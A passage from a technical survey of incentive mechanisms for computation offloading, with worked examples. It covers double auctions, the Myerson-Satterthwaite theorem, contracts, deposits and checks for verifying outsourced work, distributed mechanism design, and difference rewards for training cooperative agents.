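Selfish stations send away too many tasks because doing so saves their own energy, and they ignore the energy the receiving stations use. The size of the gap is less certain because the printed settings are inconsistent. Sending 0.2 megabits over a 100-megabit network takes 2 milliseconds, but the paper uses 200. At 200 milliseconds per task, the network could carry fewer than five tasks a second, while the stations receive hundreds. Congestion is the largest part of the selfish delay, so the ratio of 1.54 may depend heavily on the 200-millisecond figure.

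The selfish stations also cooperate more than real owners would. They choose where their own tasks go but have to accept whatever the others send. Owners who could refuse would do so, and the stations would then share no work. Compared with no sharing, the scheme cut delay by 55% when tasks arrived in bursts and by 37.5% when arrivals depended on earlier ones. A payment system could make these savings possible, but Chen, Zhou and Xu don't design one. They treat the energy budgets as the result of some other incentive mechanism.

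### The missing six

Suppose a task is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a seller 4 to run, so the trade creates a gain of 6. Under the VCG rule from the previous section, the buyer pays 4, the cost it causes the seller, and the seller receives 10, the benefit it brings the buyer. Each gains 6, but the trade created only 6 in total, so the operator has to pay the other 6.

Two simpler rules avoid the deficit and fail in other ways.

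| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 4 | 10 | The operator loses 6 |
| A price halfway between the two reports | 7 | 7 | The buyer can bid 5 and pay only 4.5 |
| A fixed price of 7 | 7 | 7 | A buyer with a value of 6 would not trade, although the seller's cost is 4 |

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer rule can escape the conflict. Their theorem has these conditions:

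- One seller can supply one item to one buyer.
- The buyer knows its own value and the seller knows its own cost, but each knows only how likely the other's possible figures are. The two figures are independent.
- The ranges of possible values and costs overlap, so trade is worthwhile in some cases and not in others.
- Each agent's gain is simply its value or cost combined with the money it pays or receives.

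Under these conditions, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can achieve every worthwhile trade, keep both sides willing to take part and make honest reporting an equilibrium. The theorem assumes only a weak form of incentive compatibility, in which honesty is the best policy on average when the other side is honest. Truthful mechanisms must meet a stricter standard, so the theorem applies to them too.

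*Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that the gain from trade is too small to pay both the buyer and the seller enough to keep them honest. A buyer with a high value could claim a slightly lower one and still trade almost as often at a better price, so the rules have to leave it at least as well off for telling the truth. The same goes for a seller with a low cost.

In the textbook example in *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a buyer's value and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, the average gain is 1/6. But getting both to report honestly requires leaving each of them an average of 1/6, so the average shortfall is 1/6 per meeting. If the price is instead halfway between their reports, they can reach an equilibrium in which the buyer understates the value and the seller overstates the cost. They then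 trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, and realise 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gain. No mechanism without a subsidy does better in this example.

A fixed price is enough when the range of possible values lies above the range of possible costs, with no overlap. If a task is always worth between 8 and 12 and always costs between 2 and 6, a fixed price of 7 brings about every trade, and nobody has to report their value or cost. An operator who knows that phones can run a task for 1 or 2 cents, and that requesters value it at 5 cents or more, can therefore set a price between 2 and 5 cents instead of running an auction.

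### Giving up the least valuable trade

With several buyers and sellers, the operator can keep bidding truthful and the budget balanced while losing little efficiency. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) presents an auction for traders who each want to buy or sell one unit of the same good. Suppose the buyers' values are 10, 8 and 5, and the sellers' costs are 3, 7.5 and 12.

1. The operator ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest ask up. The pairs are 10 with 3, 8 with 7.5, and 5 with 12.
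2. It counts the worthwhile pairs. There are two, with gains of 7 and 0.5.
3. It takes the average of the first pair that should not trade, which is (5 + 12)/2 = 8.5. If this price suited the last worthwhile pair, everyone in the two worthwhile pairs would trade at it.
4. Here the buyer with a value of 8 won't pay 8.5. The operator therefore cancels the second pair's trade and uses its reports as prices. The first buyer pays 8 and the first seller receives 7.5.

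The operator keeps 0.5, whereas the VCG rule would have charged each buyer 7.5 and paid each seller 8, for a loss of 1. McAfee's auction realises a gain of 7 out of a possible 7.5. If the third seller's cost were 10.5, the price in step 3 would be 7.75, both pairs would trade at it, and the full gain of 7.5 would be realised.

An agent gains nothing by lying, because its own report never improves the price at which it trades. For example, the buyer with a value of 8 could bid 11 to avoid exclusion. The two highest buyers would then trade at 8.5, so this buyer would pay 0.5 more than the task is worth to it.

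McAfee's auction gives up at most the least valuable worthwhile trade, so with *n* such trades it loses at most 1/*n* of the total gain, but the traders don't necessarily receive the rest. If buyers bid 10, 9.9 and 1 and sellers ask 0, 0.1 and 20, only one of the two worthwhile trades takes place, which loses about half of the possible gain. The buyer pays 9.9 and the seller receives 0.1, so the operator keeps 9.8 of the remaining gain of 10. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out this weakness and offer a truthful auction in which buyers pay exactly what sellers receive. Anbarci and Roy (2018), in *Double auctions with no-loss constrained traders*, offer a variant that also does this and is as efficient as McAfee's.

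These auctions suit offloading only when the machines are interchangeable. A requester may value a nearby phone more than a distant one, in which case there is no single ranking of buyers.

### Edge servers that trade spare capacity

*On incentivizing resource allocation and task offloading for cooperative edge computing* (Chu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) handles such differences by giving up truthfulness. Edge servers with different owners trade virtual machines, which are fixed packages of processor time, memory, storage and bandwidth. A platform runs the market in two stages.

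In the first stage, each server fills its capacity with its own users' most profitable work. Requests that don't fit become demand, and servers that can handle all their own users' requests offer their spare capacity. In the second stage, the platform treats a server that needs three machines as three buyers of one machine each. It then finds the set of buyer-seller pairs with the highest total gain, using an exact method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of traders.

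Chu and colleagues assume that traders exaggerate in a fixed way. A buyer that values a machine at *v*, and whose most valuable request to that seller is worth *v*max, bids

*v* × 9/(10 − *v/v*max).

Buyers bid between 90% and 100% of the real value, and sellers ask for up to 11% more than their cost. A pair can trade only if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and the price is halfway between them.

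The mechanism is individually rational, since buyers never pay more than their bid and sellers never receive less than their ask. It is budget balanced because the payment goes straight to the seller, minus any commission for the platform. Chu and colleagues state that they don't guarantee truthfulness.

They tested it with six kinds of virtual machine at prices taken from Alibaba Cloud. With five servers, the results were:

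| | Share of the best possible social welfare |
|---|---|
| The two-stage auction | 96% |
| An existing truthful double auction | about 91% |
| Random allocation of spare capacity | 74% |
| No cooperation | 65% |

The allocation with the highest welfare left two of the five servers with a loss, which shows why even an efficient plan needs payments.

The 96% depends on traders following the formula, but they can get a better price by departing from it. A buyer with a value of 10 that faces an ask of 4 would bid 10 under the formula and pay 7. If it bid 4.2, it would pay 4.1. The platform also needs real values and costs to choose the best pairs, and it can work these out from bids and asks only because everyone exaggerates by the same known rule. The truthful auction reaches 91% without relying on such cooperation, so it may be the better choice once owners start to experiment with their bids.

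The test market was also easy. In four cases out of five, a machine on another server was worth at least twice its typical cost, while actual costs stayed within about 17% of typical. A fixed price of 1.5 times the typical cost would have been acceptable to both buyer and seller in all of those cases.

Exaggerated bids could do less damage in a larger market, because a trader with many rivals risks losing its trade if it exaggerates. *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 2002) shows that when all trades happen at one market-clearing price, the worst-case loss from strategic bids shrinks at the fastest possible rate as the market grows. This result doesn't fully cover Chu and colleagues' design, which sets a separate price for each pair, and it helps little with five servers.

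Their second mechanism needs no platform. Each server announces prices for its spare resources, buyers respond with the amounts they want, and the server raises the price of any resource in excess demand. This achieved about the same welfare as the auction. But buyers pay the seller's cost plus the resource price, and the design assumes that everyone knows that cost. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem concerns sellers whose costs are private, so it doesn't apply here. If costs were private, a server could announce an inflated one and earn more on every machine it still sold.

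### Drones that sell to passing vehicles

*Look One Step Ahead*, whose truthfulness theorem was mentioned in the first section, claims that its auction has all the desirable properties. Drones sell computing and sensing services to vehicles, and a roadside unit at each junction holds the auction for the next junction while the vehicles are still on their way there.

Each vehicle sends a bid and a deliberately blurred version of its route. The unit groups vehicles with drones that follow similar routes, because a drone on a different route is worth less to a vehicle. It drops pairs whose bid is below the ask, accepts the remaining pairs in order of their gain, and then calculates VCG payments. Each vehicle also gets a list of substitute drones in case its assigned drone fails to appear.

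In a simulation with 200 vehicles and 50 drones, an auction that started only when the vehicles arrived often took too long, and 82.7% of its transactions failed. The new design, which plans ahead, timed out in about 2% of cases. With 50 vehicles and 20 drones, where speed was less of a problem, it reached 92.4% of the arrival-time auction's welfare.

An appendix argues that the design is truthful, individually rational and budget balanced. The truthfulness proof assumes that the unit finds the allocation with the highest total gain, but the unit uses a greedy procedure, which makes VCG payments untruthful, as in the previous section's auctions. A vehicle that loses its only suitable drone to a better-placed rival can sometimes gain by overstating its value.

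The argument for budget balance fails because it relies on dropping pairs whose bid is below the ask, while the deficits come from worthwhile trades. The buyer with a value of 10 and the seller with a cost of 4 pass this test, and VCG still leaves the operator 6 short. The appendix also relies on a pricing rule in the second phase, but that phase only carries out the agreements and finds substitutes.

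The remaining evidence is a simulation check of 20 winning pairs, in which vehicles reportedly paid at least as much as drones received. When each vehicle buys from one drone, VCG never charges a buyer more than it pays the matched seller, and usually charges less, so the simulated payments probably weren't VCG payments. The paper also infers a balanced budget from vehicles paying no more than their values and drones receiving at least their costs. The pair with a value of 10 and a cost of 4 meets both conditions and still produces the deficit.

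The printed payment formulas differ from the VCG rule the text describes. For the same pair, they charge the vehicle nothing and pay the drone 6, the gain from the trade, so the deficit is again 6. If the drone's cost were 6, it would receive only 4 and lose 2, so the design would no longer be individually rational. A drone could also increase its payment by understating its cost.

Correcting the formulas and finding the best pairs exactly would make the auction truthful and efficient, but the operator would have to cover the deficit. A city that wanted the service might accept this. Otherwise, the operator could use McAfee's auction within groups of drones that are equally useful to the vehicles, but it would lose some trades.

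### Contracts that sort sellers by cost

When the operator buys the computing, only the sellers have private information, so it no longer conflicts with private information held by buyers. The operator can publish a menu of contracts, each specifying an amount of work and a payment, and let every phone owner pick one or none. A good menu leads owners with different costs to pick different contracts.

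Suppose half of the phones can run a task for 1 cent and the other half for 2 cents. The operator knows this but can't tell the phones apart. If a phone runs *q* tasks, the operator saves 12√*q* cents in server costs. It is then most efficient for a low-cost phone to run 36 tasks and a high-cost phone to run 9.

Suppose each task costs some phone owners 1 cent and others 2 cents. If the operator offers 36 tasks for 36 cents and 9 tasks for 18 cents, each contract just covers the costs of the owners it is meant for. But a low-cost owner would choose the second contract, because the 9 tasks would cost 9 cents and leave a profit of 9 cents. The operator therefore has to pay 45 cents for the 36 tasks, which gives low-cost owners the same profit. High-cost owners won't choose that contract, because the work would cost them 72 cents.

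| | Contract for low-cost phones | Contract for high-cost phones | Operator's average gain per phone | Average social welfare per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator knows each phone's cost | 36 tasks for 36 cents | 9 tasks for 18 cents | 27 | 27 |
| Efficient menu | 36 tasks for 45 cents | 9 tasks for 18 cents | 22.5 | 27 |
| Most profitable menu | 36 tasks for 40 cents | 4 tasks for 8 cents | 24 | 26 |

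An extra fraction of a cent on the larger contract would break the tie for low-cost owners. Both menus give each owner a reason to pick the contract meant for it, without any bids. The efficient menu also avoids a financial loss, a combination the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out when both sides have private information. An operator that wants profit reduces the smaller contract to 4 tasks, which makes that contract less attractive to low-cost owners and so lowers the payment they require, but also reduces welfare by 1.

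A menu works even with a single phone, while an auction needs competing sellers. But to use a menu, the operator has to know the possible costs and how common they are, and be able to check that a phone did its 36 tasks.

### When higher pay buys no more work

Xu and colleagues use a simpler contract. The operator pays a fixed reward per task, up to a limit, and each owner chooses how many tasks an hour to accept. In one of their examples, the owner's benefit is the square root of the total reward. With a reward of *r* and a cost of *c* per task, the owner does best by accepting *r*/(4*c*²) tasks an hour, so an owner with half the cost accepts four times as many.

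A higher reward attracts more work when there is no virus. If a virus is present, device owners accept tasks only while the chance of meeting an infected requester is low enough, and Xu and colleagues find that a higher reward can leave the operator worse off.

A simplified version of their model, in which owners are identical and ignore the risk, shows how. Suppose again that an infected requester passes on the virus one time in five and that recovery takes 10 hours. If every healthy phone accepts *a* tasks an hour, then while few phones are infected, an infected phone's requests cause about 2*a* new infections before it recovers. When *a* is above one half, this is more than one, so the virus persists and spreads until only a fraction 1/(2*a*) of the phones are healthy.

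| Tasks accepted per healthy phone per hour | Healthy phones | Work done per phone per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

Beyond half a task an hour, the extra infections exactly cancel the owners' extra willingness to work. The operator pays more for each task and gets no more work done, so in this example it should never set the reward above the level at which owners accept half a task an hour.

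## Checking that paid work was done and that the rules were followed

The contract for 36 tasks at the end of the previous section only makes sense if the operator can tell that the phone did the work. A phone could return 36 invented answers and use almost no battery. A truthful auction doesn't prevent this, because it gives workers a reason to report their costs honestly but no reason to do the job. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes a boss who hands out computation to untrusted contractors and wants correct results at a low cost. The system in the next two parts has the same goal.

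### How large a deposit has to be

A worker receives *r* for a task and saves *c* by faking the result. The operator checks each result with probability *p*, and a check always reveals a fake. A worker caught cheating loses its pay and a deposit *S*. An honest worker earns *r − c*. A cheat keeps *r* if nobody checks and loses *S* if somebody does, so it earns (1 − *p*)*r − pS* on average. Honesty pays at least as well when

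*p*(*r + S*) ≥ *c*.

If faking a result saves the worker 1, the pay is 1.5 and the operator checks one result in ten, the deposit has to be at least 8.5, almost six times the pay.

Many phone owners would refuse to deposit that much. In *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation*, Pham, Khouzani and Cid (2014) look for the cheapest mix of rewards, fines, checks and duplicate work when fines and checks are limited. Under the condition above, if the deposit can't exceed 2 and the operator still checks one result in ten, the pay has to rise to 8 for a task that costs 1. If the operator checks a third of the results instead, pay of 1 is enough. Even if each check costs as much as the task, the operator's average cost per task falls from 8.1 to 1.33.

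Another option is to use the worker's own earnings as the deposit, as in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which describes a peer-to-peer network for running AI models. The network holds back each payment for *W* days. A worker that does λ jobs a day therefore has λ*W* payments at stake. If cheating on a job saves a fraction γ of its pay, and a check recognises a fake with probability *d*, honesty pays when

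*pd*λ*W* ≥ γ.

The network has to check a smaller share of a busier worker's jobs. In the paper's calculation, the share is about 1 in 1,300 for a worker with 200 jobs a day and 1 in 130,000 for one with 20,000, or roughly one check every six days in both cases. A new worker has no earnings on hold yet, so its first jobs need more checks or a cash deposit. An honest worker that a check wrongly flags could also lose its earnings, and reducing false accusations is the main engineering target in the paper.

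Neural networks make checking harder because different processors give slightly different results for the same calculation. *TAO* (2025) presents a design that tolerates these differences. The worker posts a deposit, and so does anyone who disputes the result, which discourages frivolous disputes. The loser forfeits its deposit. A committee also audits some results at random. If challenges and audits together cover 5% of results and miss one in a thousand of the fakes they check, the chance of catching a fake is 4.995%. With the figures above, the worker's deposit would have to be about 18.5.

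### Why checkers stop checking

If the deposit works and nobody cheats, a checker that earns money only by catching cheats earns nothing. It then stops checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. This is the verifier's dilemma. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) describes it on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared ledger maintained by many computers. Ethereum's miners earned rewards for being first to solve a puzzle but nothing for checking others' transactions, so the ledger could contain results that nobody had verified.

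*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) shows that a checker earns the most by approving everything without looking when the share of cheats is below a threshold. In simplified form, the threshold is the cost of a check divided by the extra reward for catching a cheat. If a check costs 1 and the checker receives the forfeited deposit of 8.5, it checks only when at least 12% of results are fake. The worker cheats only when the operator's checkers look at fewer than 10% of results. The two sides can therefore settle where 10% of results are checked and 12% are fake. With a deposit of 98.5, both figures drop to about 1%, but neither reaches zero. *It Takes Two* (2024) states the general theorem that no capped reward can keep covering the cost of honest checking as cheating becomes rarer.

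The operator can make checking worthwhile even when no worker cheats by planting errors that it knows about. If one result in 20 is a planted error and finding it earns 20, a checker earns 1 per check on average, which covers its cost. *It Takes Two* finds that this works against lazy checkers as long as the expected reward covers the cost of checking. But the operator then pays for every check, and someone has to plant the errors without telling the checkers where they are.

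Paying checkers out of forfeited deposits has another weakness in systems that accept a result unless someone challenges it. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) analyses this case, in which honest challengers may not recover their costs and some challengers may work for the cheat. Suppose ten challengers each spend 1 to expose a fake result and share the deposit of 8.5. Each receives 0.85 and loses money. If four of them belong to the cheat, it gets back 3.4 of its deposit, so being caught costs it 6.6 instead of 10. With a 10% chance of detection, its expected loss is 0.66, which is too little to deter it from cheating to save 1.

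Two workers can also check each other by doing the same task and comparing answers. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) warns that both might make the same low-effort guess, such as reporting that a picture contains no object in an object detection task. The table uses a pay of 1.5, a cost of 1 for honest work, and a free guess that is right 20% of the time. Without fines, each worker is paid only if the answers match.

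| One worker's average gain | The other computes | The other guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Computes, no fines | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Guesses, no fines | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Computes, with fine and bounty of 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Guesses, with fine and bounty of 1.5 | −0.9 | 1.5 |

Without fines, there are two equilibria, and both workers earn more in the dishonest one. In the last two rows, a third party settles each disagreement. The worker that guessed wrong pays a fine of 1.5, and the worker that computed the answer receives its pay plus the fine as a bounty. Honest work is then the better choice whatever the other worker does. The marketplace collects deposits in advance so that a cheat can't avoid the fine.

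### Paying several workers for one result

For some tasks, verifiable computation lets the client confirm a result much faster than it could compute it, so a wrong answer earns nothing. *V3rified* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the client catches every wrong result this way and studies who takes part. On a network without a central operator, a client doesn't want to depend on one worker that might crash, refuse to serve it or overcharge. The goals are therefore to have many independent workers and to get a first answer early.

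The client offers a fixed total reward and sets a deadline. Each worker privately knows its cost and completion time, and faster workers have higher costs. The benchmark *k\** is the largest number of workers whose total cost is within the reward. In some designs, a rule for splitting the reward is published and workers decide whether to take part. In others, workers report their costs and times, and the mechanism selects among them.

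Suppose the reward is 100 and six workers, ordered from slowest (A) to fastest (F), have costs of 5, 10, 15, 19, 24 and 55. The costs of A to E total 73, and adding F's would bring the total above 100, so *k\** is 5.

| Design | Who takes part | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the fastest | F | 100 |
| Equal split | A, B, C, D | 25 each |
| Harmonic split | A, B, C, D, E | 12.5, 14.3, 16.7, 20, 25 |
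| Auction that asks for costs | A, B, C, F | 10, 15, 19, 56 |

Under the equal split, E does not take part because a fifth of the reward would be 20 and its cost is 24. The harmonic split gives workers 1/*m*, 1/(*m* + 1), 1/(*m* + 2) and so on of the reward, in order of arrival, where *m* is the smallest whole number for which the shares add up to no more than the reward. For five workers, *m* is 4. Faster workers get more, which suits their higher costs.

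Gong and colleagues prove that the equal split always attracts at least half of *k\**, and that no published rule can guarantee a larger fraction in every case. The proof uses only two workers, who both finish exactly at the deadline. If each has a cost of 50, the rule must pay them 50 each to attract both. If their costs are 67 and 33, the rule still pays 50 each, because the payments can't depend on the workers' costs, and it attracts only the second worker.

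For large groups, the harmonic split guarantees a larger fraction than the equal split. Its guarantee is at least 1 − 1/*e* − 8/*k\**, which approaches 63% as *k\** grows, and under a mild condition no published rule can do better in the limit. This guarantee exceeds the equal split's one half only when *k\** is at least 61.

Speed is a harder goal for published rules. A rule that rewards several workers can't give all the money to the fastest, so there is always a case in which the fastest worker needs slightly more than it is offered while the slow workers need almost nothing. Gong and colleagues conclude that no published rule can guarantee both more than one worker and speed, even by their weakest standard. The conflict disappears if completion time reveals cost, for instance because each class of hardware finishes within its own time window. The client can then pay each worker the known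 cost of its class.

Their auction, called I-GSP, avoids the conflict by asking workers for their costs. With a target of *k* workers, it selects the *k* − 2 cheapest and pays each the cost of the next cheapest worker. The remaining money goes to the fastest worker whose cost it can cover. In the example, *k* is 5, the first three workers receive 44 in total and F receives 56. The auction always attracts one worker fewer than its target, but its first answer arrives no later than the first answer from the fastest affordable group of *k* workers.

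The auction that Gong and colleagues call incentive compatible isn't truthful, because honesty is each worker's best choice only if all the others are honest. The auction assumes that faster workers have higher costs, so if a worker claims a higher cost than a faster rival, it assigns no work to anyone. This deters lying, but it also lets one saboteur cancel the auction.

In simulations with up to 1,000 workers and random costs, both splits attracted more workers than their guarantees require. For 1,000 workers with evenly spread costs, a rough calculation gives about 32 workers taking part under the equal split, out of a possible 45 (71%). With 1,000 workers, the auction produced a first answer sooner than the harmonic split.

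All of this duplicates work. In the example, five workers spend 73 on an answer that A alone could produce for 5, so using many workers makes sense only if the client values the insurance. Gong and colleagues also assume that workers can't copy one another's answers or collude. A worker that computes the result once and submits it under several names would collect several shares of an equal split, and its answers would look independent when they weren't.

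### Requesters can be dangerous too

Workers also need protection from clients. Xu and colleagues model phones that can catch a virus from the requesters they serve, and work out when an owner who thinks ahead stops accepting tasks. With the previous section's figures for battery charge, infection and recovery, an owner who counts future losses in full stops when the infected share of requesters reaches (reward − 1)/6, with the reward in cents. That share is 5% at a reward of 1.3 cents and 17% at 2 cents.

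This caution limits the virus but may not eliminate it. Xu and colleagues simulated 100 phones, keeping the infection and recovery rates the same while varying how owners behaved. The virus died out when owners followed fixed instructions to accept an average of 4.4 tasks per unit of time. It persisted when owners chose for themselves, because at the reward on offer they would have accepted about 8 tasks had there been no virus. Owners consider their own risk of infection but not the risk they then create for others, which is another external cost. Besides lowering the reward, the operator can spend money on software that blocks infections or speeds up recovery. The predictions were less accurate when phones moved slowly and kept meeting the same neighbours.

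### Recording the work on a blockchain

*Fair Joint Offloading and Consensus Optimization in Blockchain-Enabled Mobile Edge Computing* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines offloading with a ledger that the devices maintain themselves. The system aims to optimise a single score that covers the speed and energy savings of tasks and the speed and reliability of record-keeping.

1. An edge server decides how much computing power *F* to give each device and charges α*F*/(*p + F*). The device reports α and *p*, which describe how much it values computing power.
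2. A learned program on each device decides what fraction of each task to offload, using only local information.
3. A committee of devices confirms and records the transactions. A committee of 50 still works correctly with 16 faulty members.

| Measure in simulation | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | up to 22% lower | other learning methods |
| Energy use | up to 19% lower | other learning methods |
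| Transactions recorded per second | 16% to 100% more | three other ways of reaching agreement, with more than 70 members |
| Server's profit | up to 352% higher | a fixed payment of 1 |

Choosing the members with the most computing power produced an even higher peak number of transactions, but Feng and colleagues consider this method less reliable. The profit figure is a poor measure of social welfare, because a low fixed payment leaves more of the gain with the devices.

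Feng and colleagues call their prices incentive compatible and say that truthful reporting is optimal, but their analysis assumes honest reports. A small example shows that lying can be beneficial. Suppose the device values computing power *F* at α ln(1 + *F/p*) and the server's energy cost is *F*²/2, where α is 4 and *p* is 1.

| Reported α | Power received | Payment | Device's gain | Social welfare |
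|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1 | 2 | 0.77 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 2.12 |

Feng and colleagues suggest checking reports against past use, taking deposits and charging devices for the harm they cause others, but they leave a fully truthful version to future work. The committee doesn't solve the problem of faked work either. Its members verify signatures, so the ledger shows who sent and paid what, but not whether the server computed the right answer.

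### Who runs the mechanism

Feng and colleagues' server sets the prices and also trains the programs that decide how much its customers buy, so the customers have to trust the seller on both. Most of the earlier designs also depend on a party that follows the rules, though this assumption is usually unstated.

| Design | Trusted party | How it could break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of channels | The base station and the cloud | Announce false interference to keep phones off a channel |
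| PRICE | The edge node | Charge the full bid, since customers can't see the load |
| DRACO | The admission unit | Invent a losing bid just below the winner's |
| Auctions for dependent tasks | The operator or integrator | Exaggerate what a winner's presence costs others, or overstate capacity |
| McAfee's double auction | The auctioneer | Quote buyers a higher price and sellers a lower one |
| Contracts for phone owners | The operator | Reject correct work and keep the payment |

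In the first section's auction, device A values a slot at 8 and pays B's bid of 5. If bids are sealed, the seller can falsely claim that someone bid 7.9, and A has no way to check. Publishing all bids afterwards would make such a lie riskier, but would also make tacit collusion easier.

In the early 2000s, Joan Feigenbaum and Scott Shenker addressed part of this problem with distributed algorithmic mechanism design, in which the network's members carry out the mechanism's calculations. This reduces dependence on a central operator but gives agents a new way to cheat, because they now calculate the outcome and payments that affect them. In 2004, David Parkes and Jeffrey Shneidman proposed principles for dividing the calculations of a VCG mechanism among the agents, including that an agent should not calculate the part that determines its own payment. They aimed for a faithful mechanism, in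 which agents do best by following the prescribed algorithm and reporting honestly.

### Paying agents to follow an algorithm

*A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) extends this work to agents who may also want to harm one another. The agents have to agree on the decision *x* with the lowest total cost, but each agent's own cost *fᵢ*(*x*) is private. In a distributed optimisation algorithm, they repeatedly exchange estimates with their neighbours until they agree on this *x*, and no agent has to reveal its whole cost function.

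An agent can manipulate the result by running the algorithm with a false cost function, and its neighbours can hardly detect this. Suppose A, B and C are choosing how many hours to run a shared server each night. They want 3, 6 and 9 hours respectively, and each agent's cost is the square of the difference between the hours chosen and the hours it wants. The total cost is lowest at 6 hours, where A's cost is 9. If A pretends to want 0 hours, the result is 5 hours and A's true cost falls to 4.

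The VCG rule removes this temptation. The agents run the algorithm once together and once more without each agent in turn, which makes four runs here. If the agents are honest, the others' cost is 9 at the joint outcome and 4.5 in the run without A, where B and C would choose 7.5 hours. A pays the difference, which is 4.5.

| | Hours | A's own cost | A's payment | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
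| All honest | 6 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| A pretends to want 0 hours | 5 | 4 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| C understates its cost by 10 in the run without A | 6 | 9 | 14.5 | 23.5 |
| A stays out | 7.5 | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 |

The third row shows the new kind of attack. B and C carry out the run that determines A's payment, and C can use a different cost function there without affecting its own outcome or payment, so that A would do better to stay out. Once A has left, C gets 7.5 hours and its total falls from 13.5 to 4.5. Zhong and Angeli prove that when agents can do this to one another, in the equilibria a single agent takes part and chooses the outcome alone.

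They fix this with a consistency check. In every run, each agent sends a central authority its estimates and the slope of its cost function at those points. The authority tests whether all of an agent's data could come from one convex (bowl-shaped) function. An agent whose data don't fit pays a penalty of 1 plus the size of the mismatch times the number of steps. Even a small penalty is enough, because an agent gains nothing directly by lying in a run that determines someone else's payment.

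The check still allows small lies. A convex curve never falls below its tangent. At 6 hours, C's cost is 9 and falls by 6 per hour, so C can't claim a cost below 0 at 7.5 hours. Its true cost there is 2.25, so it can understate its cost by at most that much, and the same limit applies to B. Together they can raise A's total from 13.5 to 18, which is still below the 20.25 it would bear by staying out. Zhong and Angeli prove that, in general, taking part remains worthwhile up to a small error.

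They also prove that, with enough steps, following the algorithm with one's real cost function comes as close as desired to the best strategy, and the outcome approaches the optimum. The proof assumes that agents choose their false cost functions before the algorithm starts and avoid anything that might trigger the check.

Zhong and Angeli illustrate the mechanism with four electric vehicles that plan their charging over 24 hours. Each vehicle can misstate how much an incomplete charge matters to it, use different figures in different runs, or understate its costs in the runs that set the others' payments. The algorithm ran for 300 steps, and the authority checked only the last few. Each vehicle did best using its real figures and gained nothing from inconsistent ones. When vehicle 1 understated its costs to harm the others, their results worsened, but its own worsened faster.

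The authority still chooses the outcome by taking the median of the agents' final estimates, and it still calculates the payments and penalties, so the agents still have to trust it. The guarantee also does not cover agents that watch their neighbours and change their behaviour during the run, as DRACO's learning vehicles might. Zhong and Angeli leave such agents to future work.

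## Training agents on a shared reward instead of paying them

Zhong and Angeli's vehicles need payments and penalties because each one acts in its own interest. If one company owns all the devices, it can instead set the goals their learning programs are trained on. It then has no reason to pay the devices or doubt their reports, because they have no other goals. Unless stated otherwise, the system goal in this section is the lowest total cost over all devices.

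The simplest method is a common reward, which gives every device the same score after each round, such as the negative of the total cost. This removes the conflict of interest but leaves the credit assignment problem. The score depends on what all the devices did, so a device can't tell how much its own choice contributed.

Consider one of the first section's ten devices, which pay 10 to compute locally or *n* each if *n* of them offload.

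| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| This device's choice | computes locally | offloads |
| Other devices offloading | 5 | 2 |
| Total cost | 75 | 79 |
| Total cost if it had chosen the other option | 76 | 84 |

The device chose correctly in both rounds, but the common reward is better in round 1. The device would therefore learn from these two rounds to compute locally, even though offloading in round 2 saved 5.

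### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed a reward that isolates each agent's contribution. If *G* is the system's result, agent *i* receives

*Dᵢ = G*(what everyone did) − *G*(the same, but with agent *i* taking a default action).

Researchers now call this the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues called it "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

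The second term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so if the agent switches to an action that raises *Dᵢ* by 3, *G* also rises by 3. This makes *G* the potential of a potential game, so the best outcome for the system is one of the equilibria.

For the ten devices, the default is local computing and *G* is the negative of the total cost. When *n* − 1 devices offload, their combined cost is (*n* − 1)². An *n*th offloader raises this to *n*², an increase of 2*n* − 1, but avoids its local cost of 10. The total cost therefore changes by 2*n* − 11, and the difference reward is 11 − 2*n*.

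| Device that joins | Its own saving | Harm to the other offloaders | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5th | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6th | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 9th | 1 | 8 | −7 |

The fifth device gains by joining and the sixth would lose, so exactly five offload, which is the optimum. A device trained on its own saving would still join as the ninth. The rule also adapts to other costs. If local computing costs 6, the reward for the *n*th offloader is 7 − 2*n* and three devices offload, which is again the optimum. Under the fixed charge of 4.5, only one did.

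### The same idea as a VCG payment

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the VCG payment and the difference reward use the same formula for different purposes. Both leave each agent with the system's total value minus an amount that the agent can't change. This makes honest bidding the best choice in an auction and makes the reward easier to learn from in training.

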